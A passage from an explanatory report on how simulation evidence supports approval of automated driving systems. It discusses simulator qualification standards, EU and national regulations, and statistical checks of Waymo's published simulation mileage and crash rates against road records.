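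The draft didn't require a particular level of realism. London says simulation quality has to be proportionate to the risk, and suspects that the drafters avoided an accuracy threshold because simulators are hard to compare. A simulator's accuracy depends heavily on how the user sets it up.

This documentation can greatly change what a set of runs shows. Suppose a manufacturer states that its simulator is valid for cut-ins with gaps of 10 to 50 metres, and that simulated distances between cars can be wrong by up to half a metre. It runs 10,000 cut-ins spread evenly over gaps from 5 to 50 metres and gets no crashes:

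| Result | Runs | What the authority can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Starting gap under 10 metres | 1,111 | Nothing, because the simulator isn't valid there |
| Larger gap, but the cars came within half a metre of each other | 60 | The real car might have crashed |
| Larger gap, and the cars stayed further apart | 8,829 | The real car would probably have avoided a crash |

Up to 0.7% of the 8,889 valid runs could have been crashes on a real road. The manufacturer also needs other evidence for gaps under 10 metres, probably from a test track.

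The half-metre error estimate has to come from comparisons with real driving. A manufacturer could also compare failure rates, as in the agreement check described earlier, but it would have to persuade the authority that its chosen tolerance was tight enough.

### The three levels of ISO/PAS 34506

In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a method for qualifying simulators, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels. The examples here are invented:

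| Level | What an assessor might check | A problem this could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of the simulator | Whether simulated and real cars stop in the same distance | The simulated brakes are too strong on wet roads |
| Development process | Whether engineers retested the simulator after each change | An update altered tyre friction after the track comparison |
| Use | Whether testers stayed within the validated conditions | Testers ran 7-metre cut-ins in a simulator checked only above 10 metres |

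The second and third levels matter because a good match with track data applies only to the version and conditions that engineers compared. In the case described in the last row, even an excellent simulator could produce a worthless result.

ISO's scope statement excludes validating individual models, such as sensor or vehicle dynamics models. The manufacturer still needs to test these separately, because errors in two models can cancel out in the simulator's overall results.

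The document doesn't evaluate the ADS either. Even with a well-qualified simulator, the results may show that the vehicle is dangerous, or the manufacturer may have run too few scenarios to show anything. The authority has to judge for itself whether the vehicle is safe and whether the scenarios are sufficient. Highways News says the method can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

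A policy lead at Wayve, a British developer that contributed to the document, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. These presumably include learned world models, and it is harder to write a fixed list of validated conditions for them.

### The EU's limit of one death in 10 million hours

The EU has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, including criteria for judging results from virtual toolchains. The European Commission defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The UN rules require the safety of a "competent and careful human driver". This seems stricter, because the average for manual driving includes drunk drivers.

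Annex II of the EU regulation also gives an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, but a manufacturer can argue for a different measure. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended the regulation but left Annex II unchanged.

For a vehicle averaging 25 miles per hour, the limit equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the US rate. At 50 miles per hour it equals 0.2, so faster vehicles must be safer per mile to meet the same hourly limit.

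By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle meets the limit takes

3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

without a death. Three ways of collecting those hours give very different times:

| Method | Time for 30 million hours |
|---|---|
| 100 test vehicles driving day and night | 34 years |
| 1,500 vehicles in service for 10 hours a day | 5.5 years |
| 10,000 simulators running in real time | 125 days |

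The second row uses the EU small-series scheme's cap on how many vehicles of one type can be registered in a year. By then the manufacturer would have replaced the software many times. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come to about 11 million hours, a little over a third of the total.

Simulation is quick enough and would cost about $24 million at the machine price used earlier. But the manufacturer would also have to allow for simulator bias. If it could show that the simulator misses at most half a death per 10 million hours, it would then have to show that the simulated rate is also below half a death per 10 million hours, which takes 60 million simulated hours without a death. No experiment described earlier comes near that precision, so the limit is more useful as a design target, which engineers can divide among possible causes of death, than as something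 to prove by testing alone.

The 2026 amendment is more specific about automated parking. It caps the speed at 30 km/h, requires the car to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path, and lists test scenarios. This is possible because a car park is a much simpler ODD than a city. But the approval authority sets the pass marks, and the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user the car must detect, so two cars with different abilities can pass the same tests.

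### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

China's first mandatory standard for vehicles that drive themselves, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't depend on one. IGARR's *China* (2026), written before the standard was final, says that authorities assess a safety case and carry out conformity tests. China's delegate told the UN that the national rules build on the GTR draft with more detailed provisions.

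Simulation results presumably enter through the safety case, while the conformity tests give the authority some evidence that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's argument. Another Chinese standard, the China Road Traffic Safety Association's T/CTS 34-2025 (2025), covers simulated tests of whether an ADS obeys traffic rules. Its draft had an annex on assessing the simulator's credibility. As an association standard, it carries less legal weight than GB 44721.

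The United States doesn't require federal approval of vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates problems afterwards. A developer therefore doesn't have to show NHTSA any simulation results before deploying an ADS in a vehicle that meets those standards. The US vote for GTR 26 hasn't changed this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA lacks the legal authority to review safety cases before deployment.

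The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the general standard of a careful and competent human driver but leaves the detailed approval requirements to later regulations. Gardner (2026), a lawyer, expects the UN rules to help make deployment possible there. If the UK applies Regulation 185, the simulation requirements described above will apply there too.

### An audited argument or a common number

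The EU calculation is a good argument against a binding numerical threshold. If authorities required proof of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, they would have to refuse every new vehicle or accept a figure that depended mostly on an unverified simulator. A safety case can at least combine different kinds of evidence and show an auditor the assumptions. The international associations of carmakers and suppliers welcomed this approach at the UN because it also allows for new technology.

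Groups that otherwise disagree both complain that the comparison with a human driver leaves too much undefined. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says nobody can currently measure whether an automated driving system drives like a competent and careful human, and quotes NHTSA's statement that the data and methods for performance standards don't yet exist. Consumer Reports (2026) also calls the comparison insufficient without objective criteria.

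The Alliance and Consumer Reports want different remedies. The Alliance opposes approval before deployment and wants manufacturers to be able to use independent reviewers from within their own organisations. Consumer Reports wants someone independent to assess the claims, so that safety cases don't become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance also objects that the simulation rules are too prescriptive, in addition to its complaint about vagueness. A rule can be both if it includes questions about the qualifications of simulation staff but doesn't specify how accurate the simulation has to be.

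Joseph Sifakis, who helped test the eight autopilots, goes further, saying in an interview that without a coverage criterion there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe (Xiao, 2026, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, "A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis"). He prefers China's rules and compliance tests to the American reliance on companies' own statistics, but his autopilot experiments suggest that compliance tests have the same weakness in coverage. Sifakis advises a Chinese ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis, though he was criticizing test coverage before he took that job.

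The lack of a common measure makes approved vehicles hard to compare. Suppose manufacturer A shows from road tests that its vehicle has at most 2 injury crashes per million miles. Manufacturer B reports at most 0.5 per million miles in simulation, but its simulator could miss up to 2 more. B's upper limit for the road is therefore 2.5, which is worse than A's, even though its reported figure is lower. An authority that read both safety cases could work this out, but the public would see only that both vehicles were approved.

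Regulators could fix much of this without setting a pass mark. They could require every safety case to state its residual risk in the same form, giving the event counted, the miles or hours, the upper limit and the allowance for simulator bias. Some manufacturers would have to write "unknown" for the bias, which would be useful information.

For now, the UN rules leave much of the measurement until after deployment, when manufacturers must report serious incidents and broader trends. Consumer Reports wants US reporting to include the miles driven with the automated driving system engaged.

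## Checking published simulation totals against road crash records

Few people outside the company and the approval authority read a safety case. The public mostly hears about a simulation campaign as a total number of miles. Waymo's road records now include enough crashes to check some safety claims without a simulator.

### Twenty billion miles, more or less

Waymo has published simulation totals since at least July 2018, when its chief executive said it had driven 5 billion miles in simulation. TechYes' *Waymo self driving cars 8 million miles testing*, apparently a repost of a news article from that month, adds that 25,000 virtual cars were covering 8 million miles a day. Each car therefore averaged about 13 miles per hour around the clock, so the simulations probably ran in roughly real time.

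Later totals appear in Waymo posts from 2023 and 2026 and in Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) cites a headline about 10 billion miles. At 8 million miles a day, Waymo would have reached that total in early 2020.

| Date | Simulated total | Road miles given with it | Status |
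|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 5 billion | 8 million | History |
| Around 2020 | "10 billion autonomous miles in simulation" | None | History |
| February 2023 | "tens of billions of miles" | "tens of millions" | History |
| Undated | "in excess of 20 billion simulated miles" | Over 20 million | Out of date |
| February 2026 | "billions of miles in virtual worlds" | Nearly 200 million | Recent |
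| August 2026 | "tens of billions in simulation" | Over 200 million | Latest |

None of these statements gives the software version, the type of simulator, the mix of scenarios, the number of failures or any estimate of uncertainty. The February 2026 post describes Waymo's new world model at length, but not how many of the billions of miles used it.

The phrase "tens of billions" is also too vague to show a trend. It would still be accurate if Waymo had kept simulating 8 million miles a day since 2018, which would have brought the total to about 29 billion by August 2026.

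Recent totals from other developers are hard to find, and "simulation" can refer to a different kind of test. AP's *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026) describes volunteers sitting in a real car surrounded by screens while researchers track their eye movements and stress. A mileage total from those tests would be better evidence about the volunteers than about the driving software.

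### Sifakis on 10 billion miles without an accident

In Xiao's October 2026 interview, Joseph Sifakis said it was completely false, from a technical point of view, to claim that a US company had simulated 10 to 11 billion miles without an accident. He wants simulated miles tied to real driving, with the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration stated. The interview doesn't name the company. Waymo's old total is an obvious candidate, but none of the statements in the table claims there were no accidents.

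Taken literally, the claim of no crashes in 10 billion simulated miles would be evidence against the simulator. Human-driven vehicles would be in about 33,000 police-reported crashes over that distance. At the lower rate that insurance researchers found for Waymo on real roads, there would still be nearly 13,000, most of them started by other drivers. A simulator that produced none would be leaving those drivers out. The company may have counted only certain crashes, but readers can't tell from the claim as reported.

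RAND calculated how many miles automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate a 20% improvement on the human death rate, and *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) cites this calculation as a reason to simulate. The simulated distance is at least that long, but RAND's calculation is for road miles driven by unchanging software, and a company's simulated total usually covers years of updates.

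Sifakis argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that random testing can't provide sufficient evidence, however many miles it covers. That seems too strong, because random scenarios can support a crash rate estimate if they match real driving and the developer has established a limit on the simulator's bias. The published totals don't show that either condition holds, so his criticism still applies to them.

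*Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), which Sifakis co-wrote with Li and Wang, says validation should detect any potentially dangerous situation, including traffic violations. Sifakis also told Xiao that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres, and that testing their combinations is harder than testing each one separately. Fifteen manoeuvres make 210 ordered pairs, and longer sequences add more combinations.

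### What developers can say in reply

The best reply is that developers simulate mainly to find faults and compare versions, and neither use requires a representative sample. Waymo's account partly supports this. The company says closed-loop simulation lets it find and test rare events before its cars meet them on the road. It judges whether a release is ready against several acceptance criteria, and doesn't present a mileage total as the test.

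On this view, the total measures effort. That is a good defence of simulation, but a developer who accepts it should stop offering the total as safety evidence. In a 2023 post, Waymo listed its tens of billions of simulated miles among the data it relied on, directly after a claim about reducing injuries and deaths.

If simulation is meant to find faults, it would be more useful to publish how many it found before release and how many still reached the road. Some do, since Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones, according to a TechSpot headline. Without more detail, outsiders can't tell whether the simulator lacked such zones or the software handled them in simulation and failed on the road.

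In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn new quirks into problems. His examples for a fleet of 100 cars include wet concrete and utility poles in the middle of the street. If simulation finds rare faults early, fewer should surface at each stage of growth, and outsiders could check this with fault counts.

### The insurance institute's comparison

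The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same four cities. The main difficulty was the difference in reporting between robotaxi companies and human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with this as follows:

1. They took the reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
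2. They dropped incidents that were off public roads, happened with the automation switched off or weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. Two more had unusable descriptions, which left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79.
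4. Of those 159, they counted the 64 that involved a Waymo without a human driver, and divided by Waymo's 49.957 million driverless miles.
5. They compared this with police-reported crashes per mile among human drivers, leaving out freeways.

Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The exact Poisson 95% interval for a count of 64 is 49.3 to 81.7 crashes, or 0.99 to 1.64 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore about 60% to 76% below the human rate. The human rate is based on over 900,000 crashes, so it adds almost no random error.

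The judgement in step 3 matters more than the random error:

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Every driverless incident left after step 2 | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row unfairly compares scraped bumpers with crashes serious enough for a police report, which shows why raw incident counts are misleading. Waymo would have matched the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of its 308 excluded incidents, which is hard to believe.

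Teoh and colleagues think their method probably overcounts Waymo's crashes, because many incidents they counted had no recorded police involvement. However, their percentages suggest a slight undercount. Records show police involvement in 16% of the incidents they dismissed, 42% of the "maybe" group and 68% of the "yes" group, or about 180 incidents in total, compared with the 159 they counted. Scaling up Waymo's rate in proportion gives 1.45, still 64% below the human rate.

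The results also vary by city:

| City | Waymo miles | Crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 (0.75–1.56) | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 (1.01–2.30) | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 (0.43–2.53) | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 (0.44–13.0) | 3.48 |

The two crashes in Austin are too few to tell us much, and the interval for San Francisco barely excludes the human rate. The human rate for San Francisco includes Oakland and other areas where Waymo didn't drive. Dense city streets usually have more crashes per mile, so the study may understate Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives an overall reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities hardly changes the result.

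Some of the detailed comparisons are based on very few crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. The human rate also includes drunk and distracted drivers. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the president of IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

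### What the latest road miles support

Waymo publishes rates and percentage reductions for its 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, from which the approximate counts follow. For crashes of any severity, the IIHS study is still the better source:

| Event | Miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | 50 million | 64 | 203 | At least 61% |
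| Any injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | At least 80% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271 million | 80 | 437 | At least 78% |
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | At least 87% |
| Death | 271 million | Not given separately | About 6 | Depends on the count |

Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, but the last row suggests it is close. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. If Waymo has been in no more than one fatal crash, its rate is below the human rate with 95% confidence. Two would narrowly miss that threshold. The count should be at most three, because the row above includes fatal crashes, though Waymo leaves out cases still awaiting a police report. The human figure may also be too high or too low for the streets where Waymo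 drives.

The choice of benchmark affects the injury figures too. Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 in the IIHS study. Waymo gives more weight to the dangerous areas where it drives most, and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that human drivers don't report. Against the lower benchmark, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 55% instead of 82%. That comparison probably understates the reduction, since Waymo's count includes minor injuries that a human driver might never have reported.

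In September 2026 Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the difference would be about 510 crashes. The adjustment is reasonable, but "at least" is too confident.

Koopman raises several other objections in *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026):

- **Empty cars.** A robotaxi with nobody inside has fewer people to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the IIHS comparison were empty. Waymo's answer is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set them off are down 95%.
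- **Risk to other road users.** A stopped robotaxi can cause a crash between other vehicles. Waymo includes crashes in which someone hits its car, but leaves out those with no contact, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits a cyclist.
- **Changing software.** The record combines years of releases. At Waymo's current scale, though, a single release might need only a few weeks to cover the 14 million miles required for its own claim about serious-injury crashes.

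A new service has driven too few miles to support claims like these. In July 2026 Tesla reported over 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). At the IIHS rate for human drivers, people would average 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance and have a 21% chance of none. Even if "notable incidents" include every police-reported crash, Tesla's true crash rate could be nearly twice the human rate.

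### Predictions made before the road results

Developers could test their simulators publicly by publishing a predicted crash rate and later comparing it with the rate recorded on the road. The nearest example is a Waymo study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, published before the company's first million driverless miles. Waymo reconstructed the crashes and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The simulated software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

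If the simulation result means that Waymo would avoid 82% to 100% of the fatal crashes that human drivers have, it would be in at most about one fatal crash over 271 million miles, instead of six. The published record is consistent with anything from zero to three, so it can't confirm or refute the prediction. The 95% reduction in serious and fatal injuries is encouraging, but it covers different crashes from the simulation, in other cities and with later software.

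Replaying human crashes also can't show which new crashes the software would cause. The software could avoid every replayed crash when put in the initiator's role and still start others on the road. In the IIHS study, Waymo was or may have been the main contributor to 10 of its 64 crashes. The rate of crashes in which another car hit the Waymo from behind was only 40% below the human rate, a difference that could be due to chance.

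Forecasting the crash rate in a new city would be a better test. Suppose a developer's simulator predicts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's current road rate. The developer should expect about seven over the first 10 million miles, and a count below 2 or above 12 would be strong evidence that the simulator or its traffic was wrong. The developer would have to publish the forecast before the service opened, so that nobody could adjust the simulator afterwards to fit the results.

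### Questions to ask about a published total

Waymo published its latest total in August 2026, when it wrote that its AI Critic examines millions of road miles a week "(and tens of billions in simulation)".

| Question | Answer from Waymo's post |
|---|---|
| What period does the total cover? | It is unclear, but probably the whole history. Simulating 20 billion miles a week in real time would take about 6 million virtual cars at once. |
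| Which software was driving? | Not given. A total built up over years would include many versions. |
| What did the simulator include? | Traffic that reacts to the car. The post doesn't say how many miles included simulated camera and lidar data. |
| How did Waymo choose the scenarios? | They include both everyday and one-in-a-million events, in unknown proportions. |
| How many were independent? | Not given. |
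| What counted as a failure, and how many were there? | The Critic looks for unsafe, illegal and uncomfortable driving. There are no counts. |
| How well did the results match the road? | No comparison. |
| What did Waymo use the results for? | Finding driving that engineers need to examine. |

The most useful single question to ask a developer is probably how many failures its simulations found. A developer that has simulated billions of miles should have found a great many, so an answer of "none" would be a reason to ask about the simulator.
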